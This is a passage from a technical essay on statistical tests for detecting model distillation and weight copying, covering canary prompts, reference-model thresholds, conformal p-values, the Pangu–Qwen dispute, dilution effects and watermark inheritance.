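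### Canary prompts against control prompts

Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, the study behind the "Weinberg transform", invokes Neyman and Pearson by name and offers a test meant for use in court. The tester gives the suspect $n$ prompts about the canaries and $n$ matched control prompts, and records the log-probability that the model assigns to each. Welch's t-test then divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

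$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_P - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n + s_N^2/n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_P$ and $s_P$ are the average and spread of the canary scores, and $\bar{x}_N$ and $s_N$ are those of the control scores. Weinberg converts the resulting p-value into a score that should follow a standard normal distribution for an innocent model, and flags the suspect if that score exceeds 1.645 for a 5% level or 2.326 for a 1% level. Weinberg calls this "exact FPR control" (FPR is the false positive rate).

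If a model scores canary and control prompts equally well on average, the t-test will flag it about 5% of the time. But an innocent model may score them differently. It might assign "Weinberg" a higher probability than the surname in the control prompt simply because Weinberg is the more familiar name.

Weinberg's experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because they involved no language models. All 36,000 trials are simulated, with scores drawn from normal distributions that have a standard deviation of 0.155. For an innocent model, the canary and control scores come from the same distribution, so the false alarm rate is right by construction. Weinberg acknowledges the lack of real training runs and makes them the main task for future work. (The simulated log-probabilities average 0.5, although a real log-probability can't be above zero, so they are presumably on some other scale.)

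Suppose an innocent model prefers the canary wording by 0.04, about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 30 prompts in each group, as in the simulation, the standard error is $0.155\sqrt{2/30}$, which is also 0.04. The preference raises the model's score by about one and the chance of a false accusation from 5% to about 26%. Using more prompts raises that chance further because it reduces the standard error but not the preference.

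| Innocent model's preference for canary wording | 30 prompts per group | 300 prompts per group | 3,000 prompts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 47% | almost always |
| 0.04 | 26% | 93% | almost always |

A preference of 0.04 is also as large as some of the signals the test is meant to detect. In the simulation's weakest condition, training on the canaries raises a model's canary scores by only 0.037. Of that, 0.027 comes from fixed terms in the shift formula for the model's size and the type of canary, so the same model would get a shift of 0.027 even if no document contained a canary.

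Weinberg's reported detection rate of 73.4% at the 1% level, for a 7-billion-parameter model with canaries in 10% of documents, is also wrong. The average score in that condition is 2.35, barely above the threshold of 2.326, so only about half of such models would exceed it. Detecting 73.4% would require an average of about 2.95. The 77.8% reported for the 5% level fits an average of 2.35, so the mistake seems confined to the 1% level, which Weinberg uses to calculate a likelihood ratio for court.

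Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of innocent preferences with real models in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They had noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of letters and symbols. They wrote o1's answers in two versions, one with these characters intact and one with codes in their place, and measured how strongly a model preferred the intact version compared with a reference model.

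Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's answers, and all four preferred the intact version, with gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. Three of the nine control models also preferred it, although the controls came from US companies and nobody expected them to have learned from o1. The p-values for these three ranged from 0.027 down to $5 \times 10^{-11}$, on only 100 prompts. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance, since the smallest gap among the students was over 50% larger than the largest among the controls.

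That is sensible, but the tester then needs to know how large a gap an innocent model might have. Finding out takes other innocent models, because more prompts can only establish that this particular model has a gap of 0.037. The alternative is to choose the canary wording at random, as in the rank test.

### Subtracting an earlier version of the suspect

If the suspect has innate preferences, an obvious remedy is to subtract those of a similar model. This is the main idea of Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI. Their method needs no canaries, but it does need the suspect's token probabilities and an earlier model from the same family. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and score each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

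$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the average negative log-probability per token under the suspect, and $\ell_R$ is the same quantity under the earlier model. A high score means that the suspect finds the teacher's answer much less surprising than its predecessor did.

The method picked the right teacher from a list for all 19 students in the controlled experiments, with four candidates each, and for seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, with ten candidates. *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025) also recommends this multiple-choice format, partly because it avoids having to calibrate a threshold. The format is a drawback for an accusation, because some candidate always ranks first, even if the suspect learned from none of them.

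Rawat and colleagues therefore add a threshold for the margin between the two best-scoring teachers. They call a model distilled only if the margin is significantly above the threshold on two sets of prompts, with the same teacher on top both times. They set the threshold by maximising F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of distilled models that get flagged. Unlike the approach Neyman and Pearson recommended, maximising F1 puts no limit on false alarms, so a threshold that adds a false alarm can be chosen if it also catches enough extra distilled models. The significance test doesn't limit false alarms either, because it only checks that the margin would stay above the threshold with other prompts of the same kind.

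To count false positives, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates and checked whether the method blamed one of the others. The result depended on which models they had used to set the threshold:

| Left out when setting the threshold | Distilled models detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All students built on the same base model | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| All students of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

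The second row is closer to a real accusation. An innocent rival may have legitimately learned from a teacher the accuser has never studied. The strength of the signal depended much more on the teacher than on the student, and four of the five false positives were students of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When Rawat and colleagues applied the single threshold that worked best in their controlled experiments to the public models, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 53.6%. Setting the threshold on other students of DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 92.9%, with no false positives in seven cases, but few accusers will have six confirmed students of their own model to calibrate on.

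All of these false-positive checks used students of some teacher, so the figures don't measure the risk of falsely accusing a developer whose model never learned from another model's outputs.

The choice of earlier model matters as much as the threshold. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rate at which the method identified GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher fell from 100% to zero when the plain base version replaced the instruction-tuned one as the reference. GPT-OSS itself has no suitable predecessor, so Rawat and colleagues tried GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. The method then ranked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues call the implied conclusion, that OpenAI distilled the Chinese models, highly uncertain, and point out that all three models might have been influenced by o1.

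### How many innocent models a threshold needs

A tester can rely less on one reference model by using many. The simplest procedure is to score $n$ models known to be innocent and put the threshold just above the highest score. Let $v$ be the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of all innocent models exceed. The threshold can end up below $v$, and so be too lenient, only if every one of the $n$ models scored below $v$. If the models are independent, this has probability

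$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

Xin Tong and other statisticians have developed this reasoning as Neyman-Pearson classification. The method sets a threshold from the ranked scores of $n$ innocent cases so that the false alarm rate stays under a chosen limit $\alpha$, with a confidence also chosen in advance. For 95% confidence, the simple procedure requires $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$. The same formula applies if the tester fixes a threshold beforehand and none of the $n$ innocent models reaches it.

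| Innocent models, none flagged | What this supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | False alarm rate below 19% |
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 100 | Below 3% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

None of Xu and colleagues' 100 unmarked students raised a false alarm, but that result alone supports only a false-alarm rate below about 3%. A company that wants a 0.1% limit from reference models alone needs about 3,000 of them, with no false alarms. A single false alarm would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

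Published tests rarely come close to such numbers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) plants secret question-and-answer pairs in a model so that its owner can recognise copies. It checked for false positives on 14 public models. In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) compare models' weights and describe the risk of a false positive as "near-zero" after testing 90 unrelated pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of 3.3%.

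In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) also compare weights, and they call a false accusation their tool's worst possible failure, worse than a missed detection. The tool had no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs. If those pairs were independent, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 2.8%. But the pairs came from checking only 15 suspects against eight possible parents, and a suspect with unusual weights could resemble several parents at once. If only the suspects are independent, the limit is 18%.

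Conformal methods need fewer models. They give the suspect a p-value by ranking its score $T$ among the innocent models' scores $T_1, \dots, T_n$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \ge T\}}{n+1}$$

Here, # means "the number of". If the suspect is innocent and the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, this p-value is 1% or lower at most 1% of the time. The calculation is the same as in the rank test, with innocent models in place of unused canaries.

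With 99 reference models, a suspect that scores higher than all of them has a conformal p-value of 1%, whereas Neyman-Pearson classification needs 299 models for the same limit. The conformal limit needs fewer models because it is an average over the sets of reference models that the tester might have collected. Some sets happen to contain only low scorers and give a threshold that is too low. With 99 models, there is a 37% chance that the tester's actual threshold has a false alarm rate above 1%, and a 5% chance that the rate is above 3%. Neyman-Pearson classification needs the extra models because it limits the false alarm rate of the tester's actual threshold, with a chosen level of confidence.

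Neither method gives any guarantee to an innocent developer whose model is unusual. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that traces AI-generated images to the models that made them. It uses a conformal threshold to decide when a set of images comes from an unknown model. They acknowledge that the false alarm limit holds on average across the known models, but not for each one. They calibrated the threshold on between 20 and 216 sets of images, depending on the test. In the largest comparison, all the known images came from 12 models, so more sets from those models would have improved the estimate for them without covering any others.

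### Why the suspect may not resemble the reference models

Finding 3,000 models is easy, since Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. But most popular models descend from a small number of base models, and related models tend to share quirks. The three control models that seemed to have learned from o1 were all versions of Google's Gemma 3, while the test did not flag the two versions of Gemma 2.

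Bin Adil and Aamir's reference collection has 37 base models. If models fine-tuned from the same base tend to trigger false alarms together, 3,000 fine-tuned versions of those 37 could provide little more evidence than 37 independent models, which would support a limit of about 8% on the false-alarm rate. The reference models' innocence is also hard to confirm, since over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. This matters less, because a reference model that secretly learned from the teacher will usually score high and raise the threshold, which reduces the test's power but makes false accusations less likely.

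A more serious difficulty is that the suspect isn't a random member of any collection of models. It is probably newer than the reference models, and so was trained on more recent web text, which contains more chatbot answers. It may be a large commercial product while the reference models are small and open, or it may have learned mostly from Chinese text. The accuser also often picks a suspect because its answers seem familiar, which makes a high score more likely even if the developer did nothing wrong.

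Suppose the scores of innocent reference models follow a bell curve, and the tester has enough of them to set a threshold that exactly 1% would exceed. If innocent models of the suspect's type score one standard deviation higher on average, each has a 9% chance of being falsely accused. Adding 10,000 more reference models of the original type would not reduce that chance.

The reference models can reveal such differences only if some of them are like the suspect. A careful tester would check whether newer, larger or more Chinese models score higher than the rest. If they do, the tester can limit the comparison to the models most like the suspect, but that may leave ten models instead of 3,000, and a conformal p-value would then be at least about 9%.

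### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The alleged offence was copying weights, not distillation, but the accusation is a public example of an argument from similarity.

The accusation appeared on GitHub in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025). Their identities are unclear. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

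Each layer of a language model has four matrices of weights for attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which gave four curves per model with one point per layer. They rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

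Yoon and colleagues had supporting evidence. Known descendants kept their parents' curves almost unchanged. One of them was a model Alibaba had made by "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its parts for each token). Yoon and colleagues alleged that Huawei had also used upcycling. The curves for the weights in the feed-forward layers also matched closely, and Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

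Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, stating that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei claimed to have trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and acknowledged using properly licensed and marked open-source code. Code reuse is a reasonable explanation for the copyright line, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

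The correlation is suspicious, but nobody can turn it into a probability of a false accusation. Yoon and colleagues write that such a match would be extremely unlikely between independent models, but they don't calculate how unlikely. Twelve models make 66 pairs, but of the 14 models the paper lists, nine are Alibaba's, three belong to the Llama family, one is OLMoE and one is Pangu itself. That is very little evidence about how similar two companies' models can be by coincidence. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, which a sceptic could attribute to a shared recipe instead of shared weights. If so, a rival that closely followed Alibaba's published recipe might also score high.

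The usual p-value for a correlation doesn't help either, because it assumes that the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly just because both rise towards the end.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a sounder way to compare weights. Developers start training from random weights, and the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. A tester can therefore shuffle the units of one model to create many copies that were equally likely to arise. If two models are independent, the real pair should look no more similar than the shuffled pairs. This gives a p-value without any reference models, because the random starting weights supply the randomness the test needs. In a study of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the p-values for related pairs were extremely small.

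This method couldn't have settled the Pangu dispute, because it requires both models to have the same architecture. Yoon and colleagues' score can't be tested by shuffling, since rearranging a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation. The method also can't detect distillation, because a student that learns only from a teacher's text has its own starting weights, and the test would correctly find the two sets of weights independent.

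HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survives. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued for days about the score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. Their own tool always prints such scores for comparison, and the strongest conclusion it reports is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

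### Can controls chosen afterwards be good enough?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a threshold set from control texts can't bound the false accusation rate. That rate is a probability over all the ways an innocent developer might have trained its model. Scoring one finished model on many control texts doesn't measure it, because only the texts vary while the model stays fixed.

In their example, an innocent model has a 50% chance of predicting the target text very well, purely through luck in training, and always predicts every other text poorly. The tester checks a thousand control texts, sees no false alarms, and reports a false-alarm rate of zero, although the true rate for the target text is 50%.

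Ranking the target among the controls would solve this problem if the target were picked at random from the same collection, but controls chosen afterwards usually differ from it. A newspaper that wants texts the model can't have seen might use articles published after the model's training data ends. Those articles mention later events, so the model may predict them less well than the older target even if it saw neither. An AI company would face the same mismatch if it compared its older answers with newer ones, especially if it had updated its model in between.

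Some researchers have tried to shrink the difference by comparing papers from the month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developer may have collected its papers long before the official cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data and the test has no power. The official cutoff may also be wrong.

In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) produce a list of texts identified as training data, with a limit on the average share of wrong entries, rather than trying to prove that a model trained on one particular text. They give each candidate a conformal p-value by comparing it with texts the model can't have seen, then choose the list with a standard procedure for multiple tests. In a test on Wikipedia articles with a 5% limit and a model whose training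 data is public, an average of 4.94% of the entries were wrong, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

This would protect innocent developers if it worked as stated. When a model trained on none of the candidates, every entry on the list is wrong, so keeping the average share of wrong entries to 5% means the list is empty at least 95% of the time. But the proof holds only in the limit of a very large number of candidates, and it assumes that the known unseen texts come from the same distribution as the candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using recent news or private documents as the unseen texts. Zhang and colleagues object to exactly that kind of comparison, and adding more candidates doesn't resolve their objection.

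A company that plants canaries has a better reply, because it knows when it first released them. Every model finished before that date is certainly innocent, including earlier models from the suspect's developer. Scoring those models on the canary keeps the text fixed and varies the model, which is what Zhang and colleagues say a tester should do but can't afford to. In their 50% example, ten earlier models would almost certainly reveal the problem. If twenty earlier models show no preference for the planted name and the suspect shows a strong one, it isn't very plausible that innocent models just happen to favour that name.

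This still doesn't bound the rate of false accusations. The suspect comes after the release and the reference models come before it, so any other change over that period could explain the difference, including a blog post about the canary. Adding recent models from developers who almost certainly had no access to the teacher would help rule out a general change, but not one that affects only the suspect's developer. Even if they were perfect substitutes, twenty models would support only the claim that the rate is below 14%.

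A company that hasn't yet released its canaries can avoid the argument by drawing them at random. The older models are still worth testing, because they can expose mistakes in a randomised test, such as prompts that contain the company's watermark. If a model from before the watermark existed gets a tiny p-value, something is wrong with the test.

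## How dilution affects missed cases and false accusations

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs will usually mix them with far more text from elsewhere. This dilution makes canaries harder to detect, so the test misses more distillers. It doesn't put innocent developers at greater risk of false accusation if the rival drew its canaries at random, because their training data contains no marked text to dilute. But it can raise that risk indirectly, when the rival changes the test to recover the lost power.

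### What dilution changes and what it leaves alone

In the example with 20 prompts and ten names each, an innocent model has a 4.3% chance of reaching five matches. That chance comes from the random draws alone, so it doesn't depend on the share of marked text in a suspect's training data.

The same is true of keyed watermarks. Neither the binomial distribution that Sander and colleagues use nor the p-value formula of Xu and colleagues has a term for the training mix.

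Power depends on the training mix. In the table, the threshold stays at five matches while the signal shrinks. The signal is the amount by which a distilled model's match probability exceeds 0.1.

| Signal left after dilution | Distilled model's match probability | Innocent models flagged | Distilled models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.30 | 4.3% | 76% |
| Half | 0.20 | 4.3% | 37% |
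| A quarter | 0.15 | 4.3% | 17% |
| A tenth | 0.12 | 4.3% | 8% |

The signal can shrink less than the marked share does. In the experiment that taught students to ask a question back, students with about a fifth of their answers marked showed 19% to 43% as much of the habit as fully marked students, depending on the model family.

### The square law

The company can make up for a weak signal by planting more canaries, but it needs a lot of them. Let $p_0$ be an innocent model's match probability and $\delta$ the signal, meaning the amount by which distillation raises that probability. With $n$ canaries, a distilled model has $n\delta$ more matches than an innocent one on average. This difference grows in proportion to $n$, while the standard deviation of the innocent model's count, $\sqrt{n\,p_0(1-p_0)}$, grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

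For a 0.1% level, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations above the innocent average. For 80% power, the distilled model's average must be another 0.84 above the threshold. Setting $n\delta$ equal to 3.93 standard deviations and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{3.93^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.39}{\delta^2}$$

for lists of ten names. Because $\delta$ is squared, a signal one-tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many canaries.

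| Signal | $\delta$ | Distinct canaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.2 | 35 |
| One-tenth | 0.02 | 3,500 |
| One-hundredth | 0.002 | 350,000 |

These figures assume match counts are normally distributed, which is a poor approximation in the first row, where an exact binomial calculation gives 55 canaries. The other two rows are accurate to within a few per cent.

Writing 350,000 lists of plausible names is impractical, and a campaign of 16 million exchanges with 1% of answers marked would contain only 160,000 marked answers. Watermarks are more practical for faint signals because almost every sentence provides new contexts to test, but the square law applies to them too. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the p-value is proportional to the number of contexts times the square of the excess green share, so halving the excess quadruples the number of contexts needed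 to reach the same p-value.

### Asking about the same canary again

A company with only 20 canaries might ask about each one 175 times to get 3,500 answers. The extra answers add no random draws, as with the repeated phrases in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark test.

Treating repeated answers as independent can greatly increase the risk of a false accusation. Suppose the company asks about each of 20 canaries ten times and tests the 200 answers at the 0.1% level, flagging the suspect at 35 matches. An innocent model that gives the same answer every time will reach at least 40 matches if it gives the planted name for four or more canaries. The chance of that is 13%, over a hundred times the stated limit.

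To use repeats safely, the tester can score each canary by the share of answers that contain the planted name, then compare the total score with totals for thousands of fresh draws from the same lists. Repeats then reduce the noise from sampling the answers, but not the noise from the draw.

Suppose an innocent model gives its favourite name 55% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time. With one answer per canary, the variance of the score is 0.09, of which 0.0225 comes from the random draw of the planted name. Repeating the question can't reduce that quarter, so even unlimited repetition lowers the variance no more than planting four times as many canaries would. If the model always gives the same answer, repetition doesn't lower the variance at all.

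Sander and colleagues found that p-values in watermark tests also level off as the tester scores more tokens. Choosing the right tokens helps more. When 1% of the training data was marked and the tester had closed access to the model and a copy of that data, scoring 75,000 tokens gave a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. Scoring only tokens whose windows occurred in the marked text lowered it to $10^{-12}$.

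### A faint trace everywhere or a strong one in a few places

Dilution rarely affects all canaries equally. If a rival never asks most of the canary questions, its model may learn a few canaries well and the rest not at all. When the tester sees one answer per canary and records only whether it matches, the number of matches is still the best score, because the tester can't distinguish a learned match from a lucky one. With open access, the tester also sees how highly the model ranks each planted alternative, and the best way to combine the ranks depends on how learning is distributed across the canaries.

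Suppose the company plants 1,000 canaries, each a random four-digit number, and ranks each one among all 10,000 possibilities. The tester could add up the ranks, as before, and flag the suspect if the sum is unusually low, or count the canaries that rank first and flag the suspect if there are at least three. An innocent model would have an average of 0.1 canaries ranked first.

| What the suspect learned | Flagged by the rank sum | Flagged by three first places |
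|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| A little of every canary (average rank 4,600 instead of 5,000) | 90% | 0.03% |
| 20 canaries perfectly and the others not at all | 2% | always |

The rank sum misses the 20 perfect canaries because the random ranks of the other 980 add too much noise. The count of first places misses the faint trace because it ignores nearly all the ranks. The tester can run both tests if their two levels add up to no more than the overall limit. Running the rank sum at 0.08% leaves the rest of the limit for the count and lowers power against the faint trace by only about one percentage point.

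### Higher criticism

Harder cases lie in between, where the model gives its memorised canaries high ranks but seldom ranks them first. The tester could count the canaries ranked in the top 0.1% or the top 1%, but doesn't know which cut-off suits the suspect model.

The statistician John Tukey described a related problem in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey called this second look at a collection of tests "higher criticism". Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, make the comparison at every cut-off and keep the largest result:

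$$HC = \max_{0 < t \le t_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(F(t) - t\right)}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of the $n$ canaries whose own p-value is at most $t$, and $t_0$ is the largest cut-off the tester will consider. A canary's p-value is its rank divided by the number of alternatives.

One simulation mixes 1,000 hidden scores, averaging about 2, into a million ordinary scores averaging 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. The hidden scores raise the total by only about two standard deviations, which isn't enough for a 0.1% test. Counting only the scores above 4.07 gives a clearer signal. About 24 ordinary scores exceed that cut-off by chance, give or take 5, and the hidden scores add about 21, an excess of more than four standard deviations. The best cut-off is about twice the average hidden score because, although few hidden scores reach it, ordinary scores are so rare there that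 the hidden ones make up almost half the total.

The likelihood ratio test needs to know in advance how many canaries the suspect remembers and how strongly. Higher criticism needs neither. Donoho and Jin prove that, in very large samples, it still detects every combination that the likelihood ratio test can detect in their model. If a fraction $n^{-\beta}$ of the scores has an average of $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$ instead of 0, detection is possible when

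$$r > \begin{cases}\beta - \tfrac12 & \text{for } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{for } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1\end{cases}$$

and no test works when $r$ is below this boundary. In the second range, the suspect remembers so few canaries that looking at the single best score works just as well. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values by adding their logarithms, fails throughout both ranges.

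"Very large" can mean more canaries than any company will plant. For one combination that is theoretically detectable, Donoho and Jin calculate an expected signal of 2.29 with ten billion scores, still below the maximum of about 2.50 that chance alone typically produces.

A single canary with a very small p-value by chance can also make the statistic very large. For a test at the 0.1% level, this pushes the threshold above 30, far beyond the signal in the simulation. Donoho and Jin therefore suggest ignoring p-values below $1/n$. The tester should also find the threshold by simulation instead of using the large-sample formula. Simulating it is easy with random draws, because an innocent model's ranks are uniform and independent.

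### Watermarks that a student partly inherits

A similar question arises for watermarks, because a student copies its teacher imperfectly. Cai, Li and Zhang (2025) call this partial inheritance in *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection*. They assume that the student's probability for any set of next tokens differs from the watermarked teacher's by at most $1-\theta$, which bounds the total variation distance between the two. In their version of the red-and-green-list scheme, the teacher picks only green tokens, so the student picks green with probability at least $\theta$.

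Each token is either green or red, and Cai and colleagues prove that counting green tokens remains the best test in the worst case. For a fixed false-alarm limit, the threshold is the same for every $\theta$. With 200 tokens, half the vocabulary green and a 1% limit, the tester flags the suspect at 117 or more green tokens, however much of the watermark they expect the student to have inherited.

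Some watermarks give each token a random number between 0 and 1, which provides a graded score. For these watermarks, partial inheritance does change the best test. If the student copied the teacher perfectly, a token with a number near zero would be almost conclusive evidence of innocence. An imperfect student will sometimes write such a token, so the best score limits how much any one token can count towards innocence. For $\theta = 0.8$ and a teacher that may give its most likely token a probability above one half, a single token can cut the likelihood ratio by at most 60%. Huber's robust test uses a floor for much the same reason.

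Cai and colleagues also derive thresholds that minimise the sum of the two error rates. These thresholds do depend on $\theta$, and they give worrying results when the watermark is faint. The table shows the results of their formula for the same 200 tokens.

| Student's assumed green share | Flag at this many green tokens | Innocent models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 133 | below 0.001% |
| 60% | 111 | 6.9% |
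| 55% | 106 | 22% |
| 50.5% | 101 | 47% |

As the signal weakens, this rule allows more false accusations to reduce missed cases. It gives the two errors equal weight, which an accuser shouldn't do.

The reshaped score missed fewer cases than two standard scores in simulations where the student stayed close to the teacher, with a true $\theta$ of 0.8. The proof for the reshaped score requires $\theta$ above one half. A student with only a few per cent of marked data could be much further from its teacher, so these results provide little evidence about how well the score detects such small amounts.

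### How small a marked share researchers have detected

The table gives p-values for the students that Sander and colleagues trained on small shares of watermarked text.

| Access to the suspect | Tester has the training text | Tester has only fresh text from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1% marked: below $10^{-30}$ | 5% marked: below $10^{-5}$; 10% marked: below $10^{-10}$ |
| Closed | 1% marked: below $10^{-10}$ | about 10% marked needed for $10^{-5}$ |

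A company that keeps its logs may have the training text, but mixed with answers to other customers, so the test material is diluted as well as the training data. With open access and 5% of the student's data marked, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ when 0.1% of the tester's text was in the student's training data. It fell to $10^{-16}$ at 5% and below $10^{-30}$ at 10%. Narrowing the logs to the right accounts can therefore increase the test's power more than collecting more text.

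The topic and language of the test text also affect the p-value. Testing one student trained on watermarked English text gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ with English prompts, but between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-8}$ with prompts in four other languages. A tester who doesn't know what the rival collected can test several languages and combine the p-values. Sander and colleagues use Fisher's method, which works here because the English p-value is so small.

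Xu and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked answers from the same teacher. As the marked share fell, the signals from both antidistillation fingerprinting and the older watermark weakened. Fingerprinting gave the stronger signal until both were weak. These tests used strong settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy on maths problems to about 50%, so a watermark mild enough for customers to tolerate should fade sooner.

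The smallest share comes from *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which marks documents by paraphrasing them. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and the owner publishes one that is about as predictable as the original to a separate scoring model. The owner later checks whether the published version, relative to the original, is more predictable to the suspect model than it was to the scoring model.

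They continued training a model with 410 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of other text plus four sets of 500 marked documents. They say each set made up less than 0.001% of the corpus. If every document reached 512 tokens, the maximum they give for sets of this size, the share would be 0.005%, still tiny. The p-values ranged from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-60}$, and 100 to 150 documents were enough to bring the p-value below $10^{-4}$.

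In the same setting, judging single documents became barely better than guessing. The best existing score was higher for a Wikipedia document from the training data than for an unseen one 85% of the time after 500 million tokens of other text, but only 55% of the time after 5 billion (guessing would achieve 50%). Combining many documents can therefore recover a signal that is barely detectable in any one of them.

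### Later training and rewriting

A rival may train on the teacher's outputs first and on other data afterwards. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data of which 10% was marked, then fine-tuned it again on text written by people. The p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, a factor of ten million. Because the logarithm of the p-value varies roughly with the square of the signal, the second round removed only somewhat more than a quarter of the signal.

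The strength of the evidence also depends on how the rival trains. With all the data marked and 10,000 scored tokens, one pass through the data gave a p-value of about $10^{-21}$ and three passes gave $10^{-33}$. Q-LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, gave $10^{-11}$.

Rewriting or filtering the outputs before training also tends to weaken the trace. Sander and colleagues expect that, as with lighter training, the test will lose power but may still succeed with enough data. How much of the trace survives depends on the type of canary. A planted fact can survive rewording that destroys most of a watermark based on neighbouring words.

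### Which canaries models remember

The company can't control how a rival trains, but it can choose canaries that models learn easily. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 canaries to a set of conversations. Each canary was an ordinary passage followed by one unexpected token. The canary tokens made up 0.0027% of the data. The table shows how many canaries they detected in a model with 500 million parameters, using a threshold that 1% of unused canaries would pass.

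| Last token of the canary | Training on the last token only | Training on the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Among the rarest in the data | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Part of an unlikely pair | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| New to the model's vocabulary | 49.6% | 13.2% |

(For the unlikely pair, the canary had two added tokens.)

To test at the 0.1% level with 80% power, a company would need about 300 canaries at the 4.2% rate and only five at the 49.6% rate.

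An accuser can't use the best type, however, because only a model's own developer can add tokens to its vocabulary, though anyone can use rare words and unlikely pairs. A canary in the middle of a long answer is closer to the case in the right-hand column, since distillation trains the student on every token of the answer. Longer canaries are easier to detect. In the smallest GPT-2 model, adding eight rare tokens instead of one raised detection from 11% to 39%.

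Very surprising canaries are hard to detect when the tester sees only generated text. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews or news with canaries mixed in, then looked for traces of them in text the model generated from ordinary prompts. The more surprising a canary was, the better the model memorised it. But very surprising canaries left almost no trace in the generated text, because the model was unlikely to write anything like them. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from generated text as from the model's probabilities.

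That setting is harder for testers than ordinary closed access, where they can ask about the canary directly. It is closer to a case where a rival first distils an intermediate model, then trains the final model on the intermediate model's outputs.

Meeus and colleagues recommend canaries with an ordinary opening and a surprising ending, so that the model is more likely to start generating them. On film reviews, the chance of ranking a used canary above an unused one was 76% for the best mixture, compared with 67% for wholly surprising canaries. But accusations require a strict threshold, and at a 1% false positive rate the mixtures detected only 6 to 7% of the film-review canaries, compared with 8% for wholly surprising ones and 10% for wholly ordinary ones.

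### How dilution can still lead to false accusations

Suppose a company tests a suspect at the 0.1% level and gets a p-value of 0.03. Its engineers might argue that the suspect must have diluted the canaries, which would weaken the result, and report the finding as significant at the 5% level. But an innocent developer could also produce a weak result, and a company that reasons this way will accuse 5% of the innocent developers it tests, fifty times its original limit.

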